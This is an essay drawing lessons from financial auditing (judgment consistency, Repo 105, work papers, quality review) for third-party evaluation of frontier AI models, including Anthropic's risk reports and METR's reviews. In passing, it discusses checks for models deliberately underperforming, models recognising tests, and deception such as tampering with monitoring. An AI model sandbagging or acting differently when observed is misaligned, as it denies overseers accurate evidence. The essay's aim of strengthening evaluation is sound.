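In 1974, Robert Ashton published *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, in which 63 auditors rated the payroll controls in 32 invented cases. Each case consisted of six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the company separated certain payroll duties between different employees. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70. When the auditors rated the cases again some weeks later, the average correlation between an auditor's new and earlier ratings was 0.81. Some of the disagreement between auditors therefore came from individual auditors rating the same case differently at different times.

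Agreement was lower when auditors had to decide what to do. In *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (1976), Edward Joyce gave auditors facts about a client's controls and asked how many hours they would plan for different parts of the audit. The average correlation between auditors' answers was about 0.37. Auditors who broadly agree that a control is weak may still differ greatly on how much extra testing to do.

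These were easy conditions, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts. In a real audit, two auditors might look in different places and find different facts. An AI evaluator has even more freedom, since the choice of test, token budget and scaffold can change the evidence before anyone interprets it.

### When decision aids backfire

A formula can make a judgment look more consistent than it is. In the 1980s, the American accounting institute published one for deciding how many items to test:

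sample size = (total value ÷ tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

An auditor tests 60 items if customers owe a company $10 million, the tolerable misstatement is $500,000, and the assurance factor is 3. But the assurance factor depends on the auditor's assessment of risk. An auditor who has time for only 40 items can reassess the risk as moderate and use a factor of 2.

Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) tested whether auditors who use a formula to set sample sizes work backward from the size they want. They gave some auditors the whole formula. They asked others only for the judgments that go into it, then calculated the sample size themselves. Auditors who could see the formula ended up with smaller samples, which suggests that some had worked backward. A similar experiment with a revised formula (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) found the same pattern.

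Checklists can also make people worse at finding fraud. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Karen Pincus gave auditors a case with or without fraud. Auditors with a checklist considered more warning signs, but on the fraud case they rated the risk lower than auditors without one. One likely reason is that many reassuring answers on a long list outweigh the few alarming ones. Asare and Wright (2004) also found that auditors who used a standard checklist rated fraud risk lower, and that a standard list of audit procedures led them to plan less effective tests.

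Some decision aids help auditors judge risk. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) compared a checklist, a statistical model and an expert system (a program that took auditors through the reasoning in stages). Auditors who used the expert system were better at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones, probably because it helped them combine the warning signs, which a checklist leaves them to do alone.

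AI evaluators can work backward in similar ways. Someone who expects a model to pass can set a low token budget, choose a strict definition of success and get a reassuring score without breaking any instruction. The formula experiments suggest a partial remedy in which one person chooses the inputs before anyone knows the result and another does the calculation.

### What "unlikely" means

People who approve the same sentence may understand it differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts approved an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility." One of them, Sherman Kent, then asked the others what odds they had in mind. The answers ran from 20% to 80%.

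Accountants use words like "probable" to decide how a company should report a possible loss, such as from a lawsuit. Under US accounting rules, the company deducts the loss from its profits now if the loss is "probable" and it can estimate the amount. If the loss is only "reasonably possible," the company describes it in the notes to its financial statements. If it is "remote," the company usually doesn't have to mention it. The rules define "probable" as likely and "remote" as a slight chance, without percentages. International rules define "probable" as more likely than not. A company with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would therefore record the loss under international rules, but might not under US rules, because many US accountants put "probable" well above 50%.

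In *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases* (1994), Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors assigned quite different probabilities to the same phrases. A year later, they reported that the meaning also shifted with context. Translation adds another difference. Doupnik and Richter (2003) found that German and American accountants interpreted some phrases in international accounting standards differently.

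Some organizations have published scales that give numerical meanings to phrases like "very unlikely." These help only readers who know which scale applies, because "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance in US intelligence reports and a chance of no more than 10% in reports from the UN's climate panel. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that many readers of the climate panel's sentences gave the words less extreme meanings than the panel intended, even when they could consult its scale, and that printing the numbers next to the words helped.

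Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses many such words. The headings of its argument on misalignment alone include "very unlikely," "unlikely," "somewhat unlikely," "somewhat likely," "likely" and "low." The report defines other terms carefully. For example, it defines misalignment as reasoning inside the model that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. None of the definitions Mowshowitz lists assigns a number to a likelihood word.

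This matters because the argument multiplies and adds these ratings. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 70%, so the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards fail is 0.3%. Another might take them to mean 15% and 55%, which gives almost 7%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, even though both readers accept the whole argument.

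A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, lays out the argument as a table of ratings. The calculation needs an estimate of how much harm unnoticed, widespread misalignment would do if it existed, but the post reports finding no rating for that. Anthropic says its claims support an overall rating of "very low," which it raised to "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz points out that the total can't be "very low" when one of its parts, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, is rated "low."

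Numbers would have exposed both problems, though they would also have made the estimates look more precise than they are. A range such as "1% to 5%" would be a reasonable compromise. In the meantime, outside reviewers can use their own terms more consistently. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each claim on a defined scale that runs from sufficient support to critical issues. Readers can see from the scale how METR ranks the problems it found, which they couldn't tell from an unscaled word like "concerning".

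### Lehman's Repo 105

Defining terms exactly creates the opposite danger, that a company will satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose. The investment bank Lehman Brothers did this in the year before its bankruptcy in September 2008.

Like its competitors, Lehman borrowed heavily through repos. In a repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. This is really a loan secured by the bonds, so the bank normally keeps them on its balance sheet and shows the cash as a debt.

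Accounting rules allowed a bank to treat the deal as a sale if it had given up control of the bonds. One test was whether the bank had received enough cash to replace the bonds if the other side failed to return them. The guidance said that a bank with cash worth 98% of the bonds clearly still had control. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 it received. The cash covered only about 95% of their value, so Lehman claimed to have sold them. The deals became known as Repo 105.

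Lehman did many of these deals just before the end of a quarter. It used the cash to pay off other debts, reported a smaller balance sheet, and borrowed again a few days later to buy the bonds back. At the end of May 2008, the deals removed about $50 billion from its accounts. Lehman reported net leverage, a ratio of its assets to its capital, of 12.1. Without the deals, it would have been 13.9. According to a document in the files of its auditor, Ernst & Young, a change of 0.1 in that ratio was material, and the deals had changed it by 18 times that much.

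Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, concluded in a 2010 report that there was enough evidence to support a claim that Lehman's accounts were misleading. This was true even if Lehman had followed the rule on sales, because it had not told investors what it was doing. He also found grounds for a claim that Ernst & Young had been negligent. In 2011, the US accounting standard setter removed the test that Lehman had relied on.

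Lehman was an extreme case of a common problem. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) collected auditors' descriptions of 515 attempts by managers to manipulate earnings. When the accounting rules were precise, managers were more likely to design transactions around them, and auditors were less likely to require corrections to the accounts. An auditor has a harder time arguing that the result is misleading when the client has followed an exact rule.

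Mowshowitz expects AI developers to treat their safety thresholds loosely. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the company will reword the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act anyway. He would still prefer companies to honor their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because thresholds are set in advance to prevent rationalization just before a release.

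Repo 105 supports only half of that position. A developer that crosses a threshold should not be excused because the result is inconvenient. But a score below the threshold shouldn't be treated as conclusive, since the developer may have chosen the test conditions. An evaluator needs both the score and the right to say that it is misleading.

### Four levels of assurance

AI evaluators also need to agree on what it means to have audited a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

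| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets and does | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that don't match the documents; hidden systems |
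| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gets partial access to the workings of key systems, plus logs and records of computing use; reruns a sample of the company's tests; interviews staff across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Gets full access to all models and may examine anything; monitors continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
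| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks hardware and tamper-evident logs; makes unannounced inspections; several teams work independently | Evasion methods that no one has thought of |

The costs are loose estimates. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can report only that there were no glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying and that the parts it examined are typical. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could might not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for those cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

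Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027.

The levels also guard against audits that correctly find a company's best-known product well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. For example, Anthropic did not plan to release the stronger internal model in its August report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers would have learned almost nothing about that model from an AAL-1 audit of Mythos.

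Real evaluations don't fit neatly into the scheme. METR describes its study of research acceleration at Anthropic as a "high-access assessment," and its use of interviews and extensive internal data resembles AAL-2. But AAL-2 auditors are also supposed to rerun some of the company's tests, and METR could not do this because it lacked access to the models. A single label would hide that gap unless the auditor also listed the missing steps.

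The levels do more to standardize how evaluators work than what they conclude. In one sample AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." Two auditors given the same time and access could still disagree about what counts as reliable or novel.

### Certifying the evaluators

Certification applies to people, while accreditation applies to organizations. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation program for auditing organizations, with endorsements for specialties. An organization might qualify to assess cybersecurity, for example, but not biological risk.

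For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI audits, evaluations, standards or training. They broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience in managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply it, and who should issue certificates. Some also doubted that certification would make practice consistent enough to improve it. The paper concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommends separate tracks for different kinds of work.

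Separate exam tracks make sense because an expert in virus laboratories and an expert in models' hidden aims have little knowledge in common. A good exam would give candidates a file from a past evaluation with known mistakes, or transcripts from a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, so that examiners could measure accuracy as well as agreement. An exam on regulations and risk frameworks would be easier to write, but it would not show whether a candidate can tell a model that cannot do a task from one that was badly prompted.

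Certification can exclude people who lack basic knowledge, but it can't make the rest weigh evidence the same way. The auditors in Ashton's study were practicing professionals, and their judgments on a simple task still had an average correlation of only 0.70 with one another.

### Whether to set standards now

A standard evaluation protocol would specify the model version, token budget, number of attempts, scaffold and grading method. Evaluators already share some software, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing framework, which makes it easier for one team to rerun another's test. But two teams using the same software can still get different results if their token budgets differ.

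One reason to set standards soon is that six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Without common standards, each auditor will have to choose what to check and how thoroughly. A company could then announce that it had passed an audit after three weeks of simple tests, and few readers could tell this from a thorough audit. Waiting also gives developers time to make their own practices the norm.

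One argument for waiting to set standards is that the methods are changing quickly. If a 2025 protocol had fixed the budget at one million tokens, evaluators would have produced comparable scores, but the UK institute's experiments suggest that many would have been too low. Some practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already limit how they work and what they can find. Brundage and colleagues support standards but warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. The fraud checklists are a reason to take that warning seriously, since auditors who used them did worse when there was fraud to find.

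Standard setters can resolve much of the disagreement by separating rules about how evaluators report their work from rules about how they do it. They can require evaluators to state the token budget they used, and show how the score changes with a higher one, without knowing the ideal budget. They can likewise require evaluators to publish kappa between graders, attach numbers to likelihood words and name the assurance level. These reporting rules could start now and would do little harm if methods changed. Rules about which tests to run are riskier, so they should have an expiry date and leave evaluators free to do more than the rules require.

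AI evaluators could also repeat Ashton's experiment on themselves. Twenty of them could receive the same evidence about a model and, without consulting each other, judge whether the model crosses a given threshold and write down their reasons. If nearly all gave the same answer, a detailed rule would add little. If they split evenly, their reasons would show whether they disagreed about the threshold's wording, the threat model or how much weight to give a particular test, and standard setters would know which to work on first.

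## Recording how a judgment was reached

When two evaluators disagree, a third person can find out why only if both wrote down their reasons. Financial auditors have to keep work papers, which record the evidence, procedures, reasoning and conclusions behind each audit. Investors never see these papers, though regulators' inspectors can read them.

### Work papers

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires an audit's working papers to make sense to an experienced auditor who has studied the client's industry but had no previous connection with the audit. This reader must be able to understand from the papers alone what the team did, when, how thoroughly, what it found and what it concluded. The papers must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. The PCAOB adapted the experienced-auditor test from a standard for government audits, and the IAASB's *ISA 230*, the international standard on audit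 documentation, has a very similar one.

The test affects details as small as how an auditor identifies a sample of invoices. The record has to let someone else find the same ones, for example by specifying every 40th invoice starting with number 452. Work that needs more judgment needs a fuller record, and the PCAOB gives accounting estimates as its example. If the working papers don't show that the team carried out a step, a spoken explanation is not enough to prove that it did.

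Auditors also have to document any information they find on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, along with what they did about it. They must also record disagreements within the team and the reasons for each resolution. A team member who still disagrees should document that.

*ISA 230* is a little less strict. It requires auditors to explain how they dealt with inconsistent information, but its guidance says they need not keep incorrect or superseded papers. An auditor who wrote a memo doubting a valuation and later changed her mind could probably throw the memo away, as long as the file explained how she resolved the doubt.

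The two sets of rules also have different deadlines:

| | US public companies | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the file | Within 14 days of the report's release | Ordinarily within 60 days of the report's date |
| Keeping the file | Seven years | Ordinarily at least five years |
| Changes after closing | Additions only, with the date, the person's name and the reason | Additions only, with the same details |

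US auditors used to have 45 days after releasing a report to assemble their final documentation. The PCAOB cut the period to 14 days in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the new limit now covers all firms for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones. The shorter deadline also leaves less time for anyone to alter the documentation improperly, according to Bramwell in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. Auditors can't use the 14 days to finish the audit, which they must complete before releasing the report.

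### A record of one discount rate

The invented fund's managers valued their private loans at $509 million using a discount rate of 10%. Competent people might choose anything from 8% to 12%, so an experienced auditor reading the file later would want to know why this auditor accepted 10%. A good record might look like this:

| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Would a buyer on December 31 have wanted a return of about 10% a year? |
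| Why it matters | A rate of 10.5% would lower the value by $11 million. Materiality is $10 million. |
| Auditor's range, written before seeing the managers' rate | 9.5% to 11%. Traded loans of similar quality offer an expected 7.5% after defaults. Three recent sales of private loans suggest adding 2 to 3.5 points because such loans are hard to sell. |
| Evidence against 10% | In November, another fund sold a similar loan at a price that implied a 13% return. |
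| Response | Gave the sale little weight. The broker confirmed that the seller was closing down and had two weeks to find a buyer. |
| Change from last year | The managers used 11% last year. Market returns have since fallen by 0.6 points. The managers could not explain the other 0.4 points, which add about $9 million to the value. |
| Disagreement | The firm's valuation specialist preferred 11% because there were few buyers in December, and still does. |
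| Conclusion | Accepted 10% as inside the range. Added the unexplained 0.4 points to the list of judgments that favor the client. |

A later reader would learn almost nothing from the note "Discussed the discount rate with management; 10% appears reasonable," because an auditor could write the same sentence about 8%. Many auditors would be tempted to write such a note.

With the longer record, a reader can question specific decisions. At 13%, the loans would be worth about $445 million, $64 million less than the managers' figure. The decision to give the November sale less weight therefore matters more than anything else in the table, and a reviewer could start checking it by calling the broker. Accounting rules support the decision, because fair value assumes an orderly sale. But if several funds had sold in a hurry that autumn, the reviewer might wonder whether 13% had become the market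 rate.

An AI evaluator could keep the same kind of record for each important judgment. For example, one of the three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 gave its help a score of 0. A work paper on that finding would contain the chemist's transcripts and written reasons, and an explanation of why Anthropic's staff gave the other two ratings more weight.

### Whether writing it down improves the judgment

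Psychologists have found that people who have to justify a decision may think harder about it, or may just collect arguments for what they have already decided. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their opinions on political issues and told some of them that they would have to explain their answers. Those who knew their listener's views shifted their own opinions toward those views. Those who didn't know thought about the issue in a more balanced way, unless they had already committed themselves to a position, in which case they mostly looked for ways to defend it.

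Lerner and Tetlock reviewed such research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under particular conditions. People need to learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should be well informed and care about accuracy and how the decision was reached. An auditor who writes a memo for a boss who wants to finish on time, after agreeing on a number with the client, meets hardly any of these conditions.

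This is why the auditor in the example wrote down a range before seeing the managers' rate. Before running a test, an AI evaluator could likewise record what result would change the conclusion.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared holding people accountable for their process with holding them accountable for the outcome. People made better judgments when they had to justify their procedure, while accountability for outcomes mostly made their judgments worse. One explanation is that people who are accountable for the outcome worry about it without learning how to improve it.

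In later experiments, however, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability helped when people could add up separate clues, but gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Much of AI risk assessment involves clues that depend on each other. For example, a model's good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model is also good at recognizing tests.

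In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe a ten-month forecasting tournament they ran with more than a thousand people. Forecasters accountable for accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning wrote explanations that did more to help other people forecast well. Holding forecasters accountable for both gave some of each benefit.

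The tournament resembles an evaluator's work more closely than the short experiments do, but its questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An evaluator who rates the chance of a catastrophe gets no such feedback. Outcome accountability can therefore work for predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many planted cases a monitor will catch, but other predictions can be judged only by the process used to reach them.

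Audit firms don't always reward a good process, even when the file records it. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel and colleagues asked experienced auditors to rate a subordinate who had spent extra time investigating something odd in a client's accounts. The auditors gave lower ratings when the oddity had an innocent explanation than when it revealed an error, although the subordinate had made the same decision for the same reasons. Staff who expect this will learn to investigate less. An AI evaluator who spends a week on a suspicious transcript and finds nothing wrong could easily be rated lower for the same reason.

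None of these studies tested whether work papers themselves make audits more accurate. Together they suggest that work papers help judgment most when people write them as they go, and that those written at the end mainly help someone else check the work.

### Shredded and altered papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen's policy was to keep only information "relevant to supporting our work" in each client's central file and discard the rest. In October 2001, as questions about Enron's accounts grew, an Andersen lawyer suggested reminding the audit team about the policy. Enron announced huge losses on October 16, and the SEC opened an inquiry. A week after the announcement, the partner in charge of the audit told his staff to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted computer files until November 9, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

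A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies, and nearly all its staff had left.

Andersen's policy of keeping only supporting material was a problem even before the firm's famous shredding, because a file like that makes every conclusion look obvious. The PCAOB requires auditors to keep contradictory evidence, which is nearly the opposite of Andersen's rule. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress also made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

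Auditors can also alter the work papers in a file. In December 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, the largest penalty the board had imposed at the time. The board found that the firm had issued a false audit report on the 2010 accounts of Gol, an airline, and that its auditors had altered work papers to hide the problems from a 2012 PCAOB inspection. Some of them then misled the board's investigators. The PCAOB also sanctioned twelve of the firm's former partners and other auditors.

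The PCAOB already prohibited deleting papers from a closed file in 2012, but the rule alone did not protect the record. AI evaluators work mostly with computer files, so they can also use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Software can calculate the hash on the day the evaluator closes the file. The evaluator then gives it to an outsider, who learns nothing about the contents but can later check whether the file has changed. A hash can't show that someone left an awkward transcript out of the file before it was closed, so the evaluator also needs an automatic log of every test run, including those nobody expected to use.

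### Three kinds of reproducibility

People who call an AI evaluation "reproducible" may mean any of three things:

| | What a second evaluator does | What the evaluator needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Calculates the results again from saved data | All transcripts and scores, the scoring rules, and the reasons for excluding any runs | Lost or confidential data |
| Rerunning | Gives the same model the same test | The exact model version, prompts, scaffold, tools, token budget and grading method | Withdrawn models, lack of access, random variation |
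| Judging afresh | Reaches a separate conclusion from the same evidence | All the evidence, favorable or not, and the exact wording of the question | Confidentiality, dangerous information, a shortage of experts |

Recomputing a result is the easiest check, and it can show whether a developer's choices changed the result. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it left out 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, citing infrastructure and time constraints. The model solved 93% of its attempts on average. If that figure covers the other 37 challenges, the score on all 40 would have been between 86% and 94%. Even the low end is above the previous model's 79%, so leaving out the three challenges could not have hidden a decline.

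A record of changed rules is useful for the same reason. In one trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. Participants averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the result. Readers can check this only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

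They can't tell as easily whether the model improved. Participants using the previous model averaged 5.6 failures, which is better, but they had four days for the task instead of three.

Recomputing a number may not settle whether the judgment behind it was sound. Anyone with METR's data and code should be able to reproduce its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. But Lorica notes that the estimate depends heavily on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and repeating the calculation doesn't show which method is best.

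An evaluator needs to know the exact conditions of a test to rerun it. On a task to make computer code run faster, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of an expert's work and a 300-fold speedup about 40. An evaluator who knew only the model and the task could therefore get a result that represents less than 8 hours of work and be unable to explain why Anthropic's represented more than 40.

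The record should also specify the exact models used. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* describes how Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs that Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming. The transcripts came from four versions of the model, two of them only partly trained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. To repeat this check, an evaluator would need all four versions and the grader. The saved file should also include the transcripts Sonnet didn't flag, since any signs of underperformance it missed would be in them.

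Developers eventually withdraw old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible in principle, but the promise doesn't give outsiders access or clearly cover partly trained versions.

Evaluators usually have little time with a model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR could have rerun at most a fraction of those benchmarks in that time. Shared software reduces the work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running very large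 numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

Even a perfect copy of the test can give a different result, because models answer partly at random. Suppose a model has a one-in-twenty chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who tries 30 times has a 79% chance of seeing at least one success, while one who tries 10 times has only a 40% chance, so the two could easily publish opposite findings about the same model. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its tests of AI research ability and in most cases reported the highest score. A second evaluator checking those scores would need to make the same number of attempts or see all 30 results.

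Turning off the deliberate randomness doesn't fully solve this. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. His team rewrote the software so that all 1,000 answers matched. Evaluators can do this on their own computers but not through a developer's ordinary interface. In practice, they should expect results to vary and record how much.

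Judging afresh is the hardest of the three and the only one that tests the judgment itself. The second evaluator should receive the evidence without the first one's conclusion, which might otherwise influence the answer. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about research acceleration, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing, but they can't reach their own conclusion from the table.

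A second team could see the evidence under the same confidentiality agreement. Ideally it would get the raw material, because a summary already contains someone's judgment. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report. An earlier METR review had a similar problem, where the raw material was 16 people's answers.

### Anthropic's staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to support this claim. The model scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, slightly too high to rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher under the 0.6 threshold Anthropic had chosen. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

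The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

The first answers were less clear, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Eleven people said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. It had good reason to, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

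In May 2026, METR published a review that found a mistake in this count. One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought the person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. According to METR, the accurate result was 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% and one who had not directly answered.

One missing answer out of 16 would not normally matter much, but "none" sounds much stronger than "none of the 15 who answered." An experienced auditor with the full file would have caught the error quickly. METR caught it because Anthropic described the follow-ups in correspondence, though only in summary.

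METR was more concerned about the question, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%, so the result could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

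The wording may also have nudged people toward lower answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the set of stronger safeguards at stake, and its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR considered both the wording and the follow-ups minor issues, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard. But the follow-ups went only to people whose answers implied more risk, so if two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

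The sample was small as well. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random and all had clearly said no, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have said yes (at the 95% confidence level). With the five original yes answers, the share could have been from about 11% to 59%. Anthropic instead deliberately included staff in a range of roles, which avoids hearing only from enthusiasts but means that some participants may not have known the model well. Some had used earlier versions of the model instead of the final one. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access participants had and for how long.

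A work paper on the survey would have recorded each person's first answer, the exact follow-up messages and replies, and the final answer. It would also have stated in advance how many yes answers would change the conclusion. Anthropic had not set a number, although it expected many yes answers for a model that met the threshold.

METR's own record of the review was better than most. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and two versions of the review on April 27. The first version reviewed the risk report as it then stood, and the second allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The first version lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. METR removed it from the list of issues in the second, which mentions it only in a footnote and an appendix. METR published both versions and told readers to use the first, but someone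 who skimmed only the second could easily miss the mistake.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, even though it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, because its own tests and months of public use also suggested this. It graded the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its agreement with each claim separately, so readers can see where it accepted a conclusion despite problems with the support for it. On the main claim, the second version gives "significant issue(s)" for the reasoning and "agree" for the conclusion. METR was uncertain about a different step, Anthropic's argument that the risk is low as long as the model can't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding and experiments while people only chose the direction.

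One weakness of the grades as a record is that they depend partly on outside evidence. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It says that without the outside evidence, it would probably have called some of the issues critical unless Anthropic had supplied more evidence of its own. The survey was just as weak either way, but it got a milder grade because other evidence suggested that Anthropic was right. Anyone planning to use the same survey on a stronger model, before months of public use had shown what the model could do, would need to know how METR would have graded the survey without that other evidence.

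## Second reviewers and outside inspectors

A detailed file is useful only if someone who did not make the judgment reads it and can act on what they find. A large audit has several such people, some working before the report comes out and others months later.

### Who checks an auditor's judgment

Suppose the auditor of the invented loan fund wants to accept the managers' 10% discount rate. If the accounting rules are unclear, the team can consult the firm's technical experts, who base their answer on the facts the team gives them. A valuation specialist tests the model and its inputs, but the partner in charge decides what to do with the advice. In the example, the specialist preferred 11%, but the partner accepted 10%.

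The engagement quality reviewer has more power. This is an experienced auditor, usually another partner, who took no part in the audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgments and the resulting conclusions, and the firm cannot release its report without the reviewer's approval. According to PCAOB staff guidance, the reviewer may approve only if, after a careful review, he or she is not aware of a significant deficiency. The care taken in the review matters because a reviewer who asks few questions will be aware of few deficiencies.

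An auditor who still disagrees can record the objection in the audit file. International standards also forbid the partner to date the report until the firm has resolved any differences of opinion. In practice, someone with authority decides, and the dissenter may remain unconvinced.

| Who checks | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in the firm | The question and the facts the team supplies | A misreading of the rules, if the team asks |
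| Valuation specialist | The model, data and assumptions behind one estimate | A bad number, if the partner takes the advice |
| Engagement quality reviewer | The papers on significant judgments, and the team's answers | The release of the report |
| Second firm in a joint audit | Its own share of the work and a review of the other firm's | The joint opinion, which both firms must sign |
| Public inspector | Selected parts of the file, months later | Nothing before publication, though a finding can lead to corrected accounts or penalties |

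Quality reviewers miss a good deal. CPA Practice Advisor (2013) reported that PCAOB staff found a number of deficient audits in which the reviewer should have caught the problem. The PCAOB criticized the quality reviews of 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB: Auditors 'falling short' on engagement quality reviews*. But the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, a staff study of the quality review standard, found that reviewers now get involved earlier and that audit quality improved somewhat after the standard took effect. The staff caution that this doesn't prove the standard caused the improvement.

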